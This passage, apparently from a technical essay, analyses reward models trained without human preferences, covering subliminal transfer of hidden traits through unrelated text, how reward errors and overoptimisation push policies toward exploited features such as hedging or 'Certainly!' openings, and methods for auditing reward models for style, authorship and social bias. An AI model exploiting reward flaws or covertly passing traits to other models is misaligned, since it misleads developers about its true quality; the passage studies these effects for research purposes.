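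### Does it help that POLAR goes beyond copying?

The *Dune* example suggests that POLAR takes more from a reference than its wording, since a reworded joke scored higher than a near-copy with the wrong plot. The lowest score, −10.36, went to a witty sentence that covered several of the books when the prompt asked only about the first. Close wording still matters a lot, since an exact copy of the reference scored 0.47, 7.4 points above the reworded joke.

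However, generalising doesn't change where a reward model's preferences come from. If the reference answer is a refusal, a model that only matched words would reward refusals with similar phrasing, while one that recognised the kind of answer would reward any refusal. The second model is more useful to a developer, and it also passes on more of the assistant's standards and less of its phrasing.

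The reply would be stronger if POLAR sometimes preferred an answer that was *better* than the reference, because that preference would have to come from something other than the reference, such as the human rankings. When staff ranked answer B above answer C, POLAR could have learned that B was better as well as that B was closer to the reference. But the reference in fine-tuning was always the answer that staff liked best, so the rankings gave POLAR no examples in which it should prefer an answer less like a bad reference.

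### Owls in lists of numbers

Reference answers might also carry traits that no reader would notice. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to remove any reference to the trait and trained a second copy of the model, the student, on what was left. After this training, the student named owls as its favourite animal more often.

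Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation of how the trait passes between models that start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, even if the text has nothing to do with owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love an animal works much like adding a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the model's internal state. Training on the teacher's outputs gives the student a similar vector. Vectors from a different model, OLMo, made Qwen's number lists harder to predict, which would explain why the trait seldom passes between different models.

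Later work found that it can pass between models, but usually weakly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and measured how far those students had moved:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
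| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast. After training on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

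Transfer between different models is easier when the student receives a richer training signal or when the training data is ordinary language. Tang and colleagues trained students by on-policy distillation, in which the student receives the teacher's probabilities for every token, and a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A forum post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, describes using normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between model families.

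The trait can also come from the choice of examples. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) took an existing preference dataset with no Spanish in it. They scored each pair by how much more a model favoured the preferred answer when told to answer in Spanish, and kept the highest-scoring pairs. A student trained on those pairs answered in Spanish, and such selections also worked on other model families. Each pair is only slightly correlated with the behaviour, but the correlations add up over many pairs.

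*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to reward modelling. A neutral student model generated five number lists for each prompt. A judge model scored each list by how much an instruction to love cats increased the probability the judge assigned to it. The list with the largest increase was labelled the winner and the one with the smallest the loser. This score is the log density ratio of two policies, the judge with the cat instruction and the judge without it. Training on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, and training on the same pairs with the labels swapped lowered it by 7.9 points. The effect varied across animals and was weakest for pandas.

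These results show that a policy-difference reward can pass on a preference through text unrelated to that preference. It is less clear whether this happens with POLAR. Magistrali and colleagues used the same Qwen model as judge and student, whereas the assistants that wrote POLAR's references came from different model families than the policies it trained. POLAR's references are in ordinary language, which favours transfer, but the policies learn only from the scores, not from the references themselves. Nobody seems to have tested whether a hidden trait in the references can reach a policy through the scores.

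### Telling inherited values from learned ones

Christian and colleagues could attribute "Freedom" and "Love" to the backbone because they changed the backbone and kept the preference data fixed. For a reward model like POLAR, a developer would need to vary the author of the references as well. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents, and both answers are well argued. A developer could build two reward models from different backbones with the same training data, give each one references from two different assistants, and subtract the score for staying from the score for leaving. The results might be:

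| | Reference from assistant 1 | Reference from assistant 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama backbone | +3 | −1 |
| Gemma backbone | +1 | −3 |

Here, changing the reference moves the result by 4 points and changing the backbone moves it by 2. If the preference came only from the backbone, the two columns would be the same. To measure what the reward model learned from its policy pool, the developer would also have to retrain it on a different pool. The backbones should be pre-trained versions, since chat versions may already reflect their developers' preference training. Christian and colleagues used chat versions in their own training runs.

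The questions should also include reversed versions, such as asking which choice would be worse. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies of preference transfer used teachers with a positive preference, such as a liking for owls. Those studies therefore can't show whether the student acquired the liking or only became more likely to mention owls. The same doubt applies to a reward model that gives high scores to any answer about family.

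A policy's own backbone can produce habits that appear to come from the reward. When Chang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with BLEU as the reward, it began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the reference answers contained the word. Llama models trained the same way rarely did this, so Chang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning amplified a faint tendency from Qwen's pre-training. Lecture notes from MIT offer a similar interpretation of subliminal learning, that it strengthens tendencies a model already has.

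But the reward also affected how the model opened its answers. When Chang and colleagues replaced BLEU with a trained reward model, the same Qwen model opened 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!" instead.

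## How errors in the reward reach the fine-tuned policy

Reinforcement learning made Qwen habitually open its responses with "Certainly!" or "Sure!", which Chang and colleagues had not intended. The formula for the optimal policy helps explain how a small error in the reward scores can have such a large effect.

### True value plus error

Write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=v(x,y)+e(x,y)$$

where v is an answer's true value and e is the reward model's error. Someone has to choose a standard before this split means anything. If Ann wants caveats in medical answers and Ben doesn't, an extra point for caveats belongs to v by Ann's standard and to e by Ben's. The ideal policy becomes

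$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{v(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{e(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Apart from the rescaling, this is the policy that a perfect reward would produce, multiplied by exp(e/β). If an answer scores one point too high, its probability relative to correctly scored answers is multiplied by 7.4 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

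The harm from an error in the reward depends on how the error varies between answers to the same prompt. An error that is the same for every answer cancels out and does no harm. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, removes such an error explicitly by sampling a group of answers to each prompt and subtracting the group's average score.

Random errors do more harm, though less than one might expect. Suppose that true value and error vary independently across the starting policy's answers, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With β = 0.5, training raises the average true value by 2 points, exactly as a perfect reward would. It also raises the average error by 2 points, so half of the apparent improvement isn't real. The policy also ends up further from its starting point, at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4 instead of the 2 it would reach with a perfect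 reward. If the developer allowed a divergence of only 2, the true gain would be 1.4 points.

Random errors do the most damage among the very highest scores, as in Fan and colleagues' best-of-N selection. They also do harm if they are larger for some kinds of answer than for others. If the errors average zero everywhere but have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar answers and 1 for unusual ones, training with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of an unusual answer by 4.5, because overestimated answers gain more probability than underestimated ones lose.

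An error tied to a feature is worse, because it pushes every answer with that feature in the same direction. If a reward model overrates answers with bullet points by 0.5, and the starting policy uses bullet points in 20% of its answers, the ideal policy uses them in 40% with β = 0.5, 65% with β = 0.25 and 97% with β = 0.1.

*Checking the Checkers* reports the same contrast in 58 studies of automatic answer-checking. In one, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%. In another study, on arithmetic, a policy trained with a faulty checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" solved only 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the checker instead accepted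 any answer that began with "Certainly", the policy solved 64.3%. The damage was greater when the policy already used the trigger more often and when the trigger earned more extra reward. These checkers only pass or fail an answer, but a policy can exploit a reward model that overrates a feature in a similar way.

### Overshooting the target

Even a reward without any estimation error can take a policy too far. Suppose the reward is exactly the log density ratio of a target policy to the starting policy. The ideal policy is then proportional to

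$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, training ends exactly at the target. If the starting policy uses bullet points 20% of the time and the target 60%, the odds have to rise from 0.25 to 1.5, a factor of six. Applying the reward at twice the matching strength (β = 0.5) multiplies the odds by six again:

| Strength of the reward, 1/β | Odds of bullet points | Share of answers with bullet points |
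| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 54 | 98% |

Geng and colleagues' student overshot in a similar way when it filled its answers with bold headings.

Matching strength is safe only if the denominator of the ratio is the starting policy. POLAR's ideal score instead compares the policy that wrote the reference with the rest of the policy pool. Suppose that policy uses bullet points 60% of the time and the rest of the pool uses them 20% of the time. If the starting policy also uses them 60% of the time, it already matches the target, but with β = 1 the reward still multiplies its odds of using them by six, which raises its rate to 90%.

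Retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning helps keep errors in the reward from reaching the policy. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to score GPT-5 Chat's answers above a student's answers to the same prompts. No one judged the pairs, so this is direct evidence about reward models trained on source labels, which record only which model wrote each answer. They updated the reward model at every step, which makes its ideal score for an answer the log ratio of the teacher's probability of giving it to the current student's. Once the student matches the teacher, that score is the same for every answer, so the reward no longer favors one answer over another.

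In practice, this made training unstable, because the reward model stopped penalizing mistakes that the student no longer made but could make again. Ma and colleagues therefore stored recent comparisons and drew half of each training batch from them. Students trained this way scored 1.7 to 5.3 points higher on judged conversations than their starting versions, and 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than students trained on fresh comparisons alone. However, the stored comparisons reintroduce a little overshoot. If the student has matched the teacher's 60% rate of bullet points but its stored answers average 40%, bullet points still earn 0.41 points until newer answers replace the old ones.

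Comparing each answer with a single reference doesn't avoid the problem. An exact copy of the reference got the top score in POLAR's published examples, but the policy can't see the reference, so it can't copy it. Suppose that references for a certain kind of question use bullet points 60% of the time, at random, and that matching the reference's format is worth 4 points. Bullet points then earn 0.8 points more than prose on average. With β = 0.25, a policy that starts out using bullet points 20% of the time ends up using them 86% of the time, far more often than the references do.

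### A penalty on distance limits good and bad changes alike

Developers can limit overshoot by raising β, but that holds back the changes they want as well as the others.

Suppose a reward model gives one point for a correct answer and one point for hedging words such as "possibly". Correctness really is worth a point, but hedging makes an answer half a point worse. The starting policy is correct 50% of the time and hedges 10% of the time, independently. The ideal policies are:

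| β | Correct | Hedged | Average reward | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 50% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 86% | 1.84 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The reward rises with each row of the table, while the true value peaks and then loses most of its gain. Correctness improves first because the policy starts with more correct answers than hedged ones. Once nearly every answer is correct, only more hedging can raise the reward further.

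A developer who knew the last column could stop near β = 0.5. But no value of β gives 88% correct answers without 45% hedged ones, because β divides the reward for both features by the same number. To change the balance between correctness and hedging, the developer has to change the reward or the starting policy. She also can't use the reward to find the best β, because the reward keeps rising past that point.

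### Small average errors and large losses

A reward model can look nearly perfect on test answers and still produce a bad policy. Researchers usually measure the harm as *regret*, the gap in true value between the best available policy and the trained one. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 answers from the starting policy are equally good and get the correct score. The remaining one is a point worse but scores five points higher. The average error is only 0.006 points. With β = 0.5, the policy that maximizes the training objective gives the bad answer 96% of the time, so its regret is nearly a full point. With β = 1, that share falls to 13%.

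Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, similarly observe that hand-written rewards in simulated control tasks can lead to very poor behaviour even though correcting them in a few situations might be enough to fix it. For example, a reward for average traffic speed can lead cars to block a motorway's entry ramps. Their method keeps the original reward and learns a correction (−e in the notation above) by asking people to compare the trained policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy. This needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

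The formula describes where ideal training ends, but real training may stop long before a rare answer takes over. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that wrong scores for sufficiently improbable answers hardly change the policy within a fixed training time. The proof covers a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. The probability below which it applies shrinks as exp(−10B²T), where T is the training time and B measures the size of the policy's inputs. With B = 1, each extra unit of training time lowers that limit by a factor of about 22,000, so the result is reassuring mainly for short training runs.

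*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward has a heavy-tailed distribution, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a score above t eventually falls more slowly than every exponential as t increases.

A policy can raise its average reward while diverging little from the starting policy by very rarely giving extremely overrated answers. Suppose the starting policy's probability of scoring above t is 1/t³. A policy that gives answers scoring above 1,000 once in every 1,000 replies gains at least a point of average reward, at a divergence of about 0.013. Giving answers that score above a million once in every million replies gains as much, at a divergence of about 0.00003. If the probability were e^−t instead, either strategy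 would require a divergence of about 1. When only the errors are heavy-tailed, such a policy can have an enormous reward and no more true value than the starting policy. The theorem guarantees that these policies exist, but not that training will find them.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β raises true value without limit if true value and error are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit. They examined two reward models trained on preferences and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for answers with extreme scores. A policy that 1% of the time gave the highest-scoring answer they found would have had a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

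In its ideal form, a reward model trained on source labels has some built-in protection against reward errors, because very high scores are rare. If the score is log(p/q), the probability under q of a score above t is at most e^−t, because the average of p/q under q is 1. A score above 10 therefore occurs in at most about one in 22,000 answers drawn from q. For POLAR, q is an average over the pool of policies, so the bound is looser for any single policy in it, but the tail is still light. The bound doesn't cover policies outside the pool or errors by a network that only approximates the ratio. No one seems to have measured the tails of such a model.

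Even light-tailed errors can undermine selection if they depend on an answer's true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true value follows a bell curve. Scores are exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones, with errors that average zero. Selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields ordinary answers whose scores were raised by error. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the true value as 0. It should be 1, the top of the noisy range, which is still ordinary.) In the hedging example, the error also depends on true value, because the feature that the reward model overrates makes answers worse.

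### Accurate reward models can be poor teachers

If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all scores between 0.500 and 0.501, a policy learns from it very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem about *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores of a policy's own answers to a prompt are spread. The time needed to raise the average reward, or the true value, by a given amount grows at least as fast as

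$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach arbitrarily slowly while an almost completely inaccurate one teaches quickly, by giving one good answer a much higher score than everything else. The first theorem holds for language models in general, and the comparison holds for a simplified policy that stores each answer's probability separately. Both assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

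In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Razin and colleagues treated scores from ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true value of an answer. After one pass through the data, the gain in true value correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to a reward they built to be perfectly accurate but with little variance. For roughly the first two passes, training with one of the less accurate reward models raised true value more than training with ArmoRM itself. In longer runs, the gain from such substitutes for ArmoRM levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

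Reward variance might explain why pre-training improved POLAR's results in reinforcement learning but did not improve its preference accuracy at 7B. Testing this would require measuring how widely POLAR's scores vary across one policy's answers, with and without pre-training.

The variance in reward also has to come from the right features. In the earlier pool of two policies, bullet points raised the reward by 4.39 and correctness raised it by 0.98. If a policy uses bullet points half the time and is right half the time, 95% of the variance in its reward comes from the bullet points. The policy would learn quickly from such a reward model, but mostly about formatting.

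Shang and colleagues add that some errors speed up learning. In one of their simulations, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer, training on the true values gets stuck there for a long time. Scoring the mediocre answer at −1, which is wrong, sends the policy straight to the best one. They saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. If one was much easier, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while rewarding only complete success taught both. (In some other cases, partial credit worked better.)

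They then designed accuracy measures that ignore errors unlikely to do harm, and tested them with 13 reward models and four policies. The new measures usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Over-optimisation since 2022

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton named the pattern in the hedging table *overoptimization*. They used one reward model as the true standard and trained policies against others. As the policies moved further from their starting point, their score under the standard rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in the reward models the policies were trained against depended on the answers' true value.

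Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that write out a verdict on two stories. Their standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, which they used to label the training data for smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges reason before giving a verdict, and others answer at once.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the standard more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the standard gave higher ratings to policies trained with the judges that answered immediately. The most accurate version of a single judge didn't always produce the best policy either. One reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

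Some runs clearly showed over-optimisation. One policy with 4 billion parameters, trained by a reasoning judge of the same size, reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. Larger policies peaked earlier under reasoning judges, perhaps because they exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner. But weakening the penalty on distance improved the standard's ratings across most of the range that Raychev and colleagues tried, so a strong penalty can also prevent some improvement.

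This result depends on the judge used as the standard, which also answers immediately. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from policies trained with the quick judges 42 times, which is little better than chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy began with the same line. The standard judge still rated them highly, so its score can miss repetition that anyone reading several stories would notice. All these judges learned preferences derived from human votes, and it is unknown whether models trained on source labels scale in the same way.

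*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) studies "oversensitivity", where a reward model gives different scores to equally good answers. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, but Skywork's first reward model scores Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, which is lower than its score for a player who didn't win. On a benchmark of questions with several right answers, the same model ranked right answers above wrong ones 99.2% of the time but treated equally good answers as equal only 42.4% of the time.

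To see whether policies exploit such gaps, the researchers trained a reward model on two kinds of pairs. In 80% of them, the preferred answer was correct and the other wrong, with no difference in hedging. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct and the preferred one hedged. A policy trained on this reward followed instructions better at first, then got worse as hedging came to dominate its answers. In one run, its answer to a riddle changed from "possibly a nightclub" to a response with "possibly" in almost every sentence. The decline was milder when hedging pairs made up 10% of the data.

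These reward models learned from preferences, but the experiment imitates source labels well. Labelling by model size marks one response as better even when both models are right or both are wrong. For the two Qwen models in Geng and colleagues' main experiment, that would happen on 59% of school maths problems if their successes were independent. The reward model can't learn about correctness from those labels, only about other differences between the responses. These differences may be more varied than hedging, and some may reflect better explanations, so the harm needn't be three times as large.

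Small gaps between scores can have a large effect under GRPO, because it also divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. If eight answers are equally good but four score 0.51 and four score 0.49, that gap changes the policy about as much as a gap of ten points would. Viswanathan and colleagues reduce the problem by estimating how uncertain each score is and giving the same rank to answers with similar scores. In 24 comparisons using real reward models, this clearly improved the policy ten times and never clearly made it worse. But it can't remove the effect of a large weight on style, because answers in different styles would still get different ranks.

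### Gains that don't come from the reward

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains from random rewards mainly to memorised test problems. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards consistently improved performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that training on uninformative rewards leads Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

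Other methods take the reward from the policy itself. In majority voting, the policy answers a question many times, and each attempt that agrees with the most common answer earns one point. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) put this reward into the formula for the ideal policy. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by up to exp(1/β). If that answer starts with a probability of 40%, then with β = 1 it can reach 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three, whether or not it is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the policy eventually gives only the majority answer, as long as that answer stays the same and every round makes it more likely.

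The voting reward is most misleading for moderately common answers. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), very common answers are mostly right and rare ones are mostly wrong, but moderately common ones could be either.

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, the model at first performed about as well as a version trained on correct answers, but then its performance declined while its reward kept rising. Even with the best settings they found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Other rewards based on the model's own confidence failed in ways that follow from their formulas. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short answers, so the policy's answers became too short. Averaging the model's certainty over the tokens favours predictable text, and the policy began to repeat itself.

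These experiments involve no separate reward model, but a similar strengthening of existing abilities may explain part of what Fan and colleagues' policy gained with an untrained scoring layer. However, He and colleagues expect rewards drawn from unlabelled text to improve a policy further than its own votes can, because a corpus contains information that the policy lacks. Reward-based scaling may benefit from this, though information about which text follows which doesn't necessarily indicate quality.

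A model can improve on a benchmark even if the reward is wrong about the training problems. He et al. trained the Qwen model separately on each of six problems for which its highest-rewarded attempt was mostly wrong. The model began to give the right answer to two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

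## How to audit a reward model that no one's preferences trained

A policy can improve even when its reward is wrong, so the policy's benchmark scores are a poor test of the reward model. A developer can learn more by checking each place where values can enter: the labels, the policy pool, the backbone and the reference answers. Six audits together cover these places, and the first can be run before training anything.

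| Audit | What it asks | Where the procedure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | What could a model learn from these labels? | Published, for preference data |
| Matched pairs | Does the score follow quality or authorship? | Published for single features; the two-way design follows from the theory of same-policy labels |
| Reference swap | Does the preference come from the reference? | Follows from how POLAR scores answers |
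| Pool swap | Does the preference come from the policy pool? | Follows from the formula for the ideal score |
| Reward comparison | How differently do two reward models rank answers? | Published |
| Short training run | Which behaviours does the reward change? | Published |

### Which features predict the label?

To audit the data, a developer describes each answer by simple features, such as length and number of bullet points, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from those features alone. With same-policy labels, the features have to compare the candidates with the reference, for instance by which one is closer to it in length.

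High accuracy is a warning sign. In the earlier example, where 70% of one model's answers and 50% of the other's were good, even a perfect judge of quality reached only 60% accuracy. If a classifier that uses only style reaches 90% on such data, a reward model trained on those labels will mostly learn style.

*UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for features. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, every answer with a certain kind of apologetic refusal had the same label. On the questions about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features predicted the label. There may be no surface clue, or there may be one that the search couldn't express.

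A feature that barely predicts the labels can still strongly affect the trained model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind several Skywork reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the preferred answer only 54.4% of the time. Yet on specially written test pairs, the trained reward models' preferences about jargon differed from people's more than half the time. Auditing the data shows which preferences a model could learn, so the developer still has to test the trained model.

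An audit can also start from a bad behaviour and trace it back to the training data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted training pairs to make a reward model less sensitive to style. Its accuracy rose by 14.2 points on questions where style points to the wrong answer, but it got worse at one kind of safety question. They traced that decline to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation.

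### Does the score follow quality or authorship?

The second audit separates two things that policy-difference data mixes together. The developer collects correct and wrong answers from each of two policies and compares the average scores. The numbers here are invented:

| | Written by policy A | Written by policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Within each column, where the author is the same, correct answers score 0.5 or 0.7 points higher than wrong ones. Within each row, where correctness is the same, answers from policy A score 1.8 or 2.0 points higher than answers from policy B. Authorship therefore affects the score about three times as much as correctness does, and a wrong answer from A beats a correct one from B by 1.3 points. A test that only paired A's correct answers with B's wrong ones would find a gap of 2.5 points and make this reward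 model look excellent. For a model like POLAR, the developer should repeat the table with references from A, from B and from a third policy.

Correctness is easy to check for factual questions. For other questions, the usual method is to rewrite an answer so that only one feature changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness to an answer. They then had it rewrite the result to remove the added feature, so that both versions being compared were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models' preferences differed from the majority's on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% for list formatting, which both the models and people tended to favour. Because a strong preference for a style can match what people want, the developer needs some human judgements to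 tell whether it is a fault.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the rankings. Using school maths problems, it compared wrong answers of normal length with two versions of the correct answer, a normal one of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. An older model favoured the padded version, while several newer ones penalised it, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model otherwise got right, the five models favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time.

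They also tested for authorship directly. For each of ten language models, they calculated how probable an answer was under that model compared with the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=\frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}-\operatorname{median}_{k\neq m}\frac{\log P_k(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

They then correlated this number with the reward across 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Removing a single direction from the reward model's internal state reduced the length and hedging biases, but it is unlikely to fix this one because style is entangled with content.

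The formula is close to the log density ratio that a reward model learns from same-policy labels, so the test suits POLAR well. If pre-training worked as intended, the correlation should be far above 0.1 when model m wrote the reference. The developer would want to know how much of that correlation remains after fine-tuning on human rankings. But better models may also write more distinctively, so the correlation alone can't separate style from quality, and the developer still needs the two-way table.

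Viswanathan and colleagues define *specificity* as the share of equal-quality pairs whose scores differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. The tolerance has to be set for each reward model, since scores have no natural unit. On their Wimbledon question, a tolerance of 3 points gives Skywork's first model a specificity of 25%, while ArmoRM would get 100% simply because all its scores lie within 0.06 of one another.

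Matched pairs only cover the features that someone thought to vary. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for other features by generating possible explanations for a reward model's choices and testing them on altered answers. From 50 pairs, it found six candidate biases, including one towards prestigious-sounding language. Developers can also use naturally occurring pairs in which human preferences conflict with a suspected bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 such pairs from real conversations. In each pair, people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

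### Political and demographic audits

Researchers use similar comparisons to look for social bias in reward models. The models they audited mostly learned from preferences, but the test sets would work on other reward models too. For POLAR, the auditor would also have to supply a reference, and the result would depend on that reference.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models and preference-trained policies. One test has 2,123 pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Their results for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, converted from log-odds, are:

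| Kind of stereotype | Pairs | Contradicting sentence scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The total looks neutral only because opposite leanings cancel out. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse.

The wording of the test also strongly affects the results. On a different set of sentences, the Skywork model scored the male version above the female one 73% of the time, but only 61% once the prompt included an explicit instruction. Another reward model's accuracy at picking the morally acceptable action rose from 39.4% to 99.6% after a similar change. An auditor who used only the first prompt would have concluded that this model usually prefers the unacceptable action.

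Rewriting test examples can also mislead an audit. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used translation rules to turn 1,843 test examples into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested became less accurate, by 4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 12. All 17 also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher. But on 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six models significantly favoured the mainstream version and nine favoured the African American Language version. The models may have scored the rule-translated answers lower partly because the machine translation was awkward. The human-written texts had no prompt, though, which could also explain some of the difference.

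Political audits have also produced conflicting results. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that every open reward model it tested scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. It also tested reward models trained only to score true statements above false ones, with explicitly political content left out. These still leaned left in 11 of 12 cases. This is the most relevant result for training without preferences, because no label reflected a political opinion. The lean must have come from the backbone or from subtler patterns in the facts.

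*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) instead compared seven older reward models with the answers that 60 demographic groups gave to 493 survey questions. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education, and the ranking of groups was fairly consistent across models. This needn't contradict the left-leaning results. The method turns scores into a probability for each survey option, so a reward model that scores the options similarly would best match groups whose members disagree with each other.

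Another problem in auditing language models is that the model may recognise the test. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), 14 models divided $10,000 among claimants. The median model split the money equally every time when the claimants plainly differed only in race, but 2% of the time when the comparison was disguised. A reward model also reads the prompt, so auditors should disguise some of their comparisons.

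### Does the ranking reverse with the reference?

Suppose a user has discovered that a colleague pads his expenses. Candidate 1 advises reporting him, and candidate 2 advises speaking to him first. The developer scores both against a reference that recommends reporting, then against one that recommends a private talk, and each time subtracts candidate 2's score from candidate 1's. Call the two gaps g₁ and g₂. Then

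$$\text{pull of the reference}=\frac{g_1-g_2}{2},\qquad \text{fixed lean}=\frac{g_1+g_2}{2}$$

If g₁ is +5 and g₂ is −3, the reference shifts the gap by 4 points in either direction, and the reward model has a fixed lean of 1 point towards reporting. That lean must come from somewhere else, such as the backbone or the human rankings. If the ranking doesn't reverse, the developer can't set this value through the references.

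On factual questions, changing the reference should not reverse which answer scores higher. Dou and colleagues' "strawberry" references both gave the right count, so a natural test is to change the reference to "2" and see whether "3" still scores higher. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which questions are matters of fact and which are matters of choice.

The two references should have the same length and style, because in the "strawberry" example a longer reference changed which correct answer scored higher. Swapping in a reference by a different author that gives the same advice also helps, and should change the scores little.

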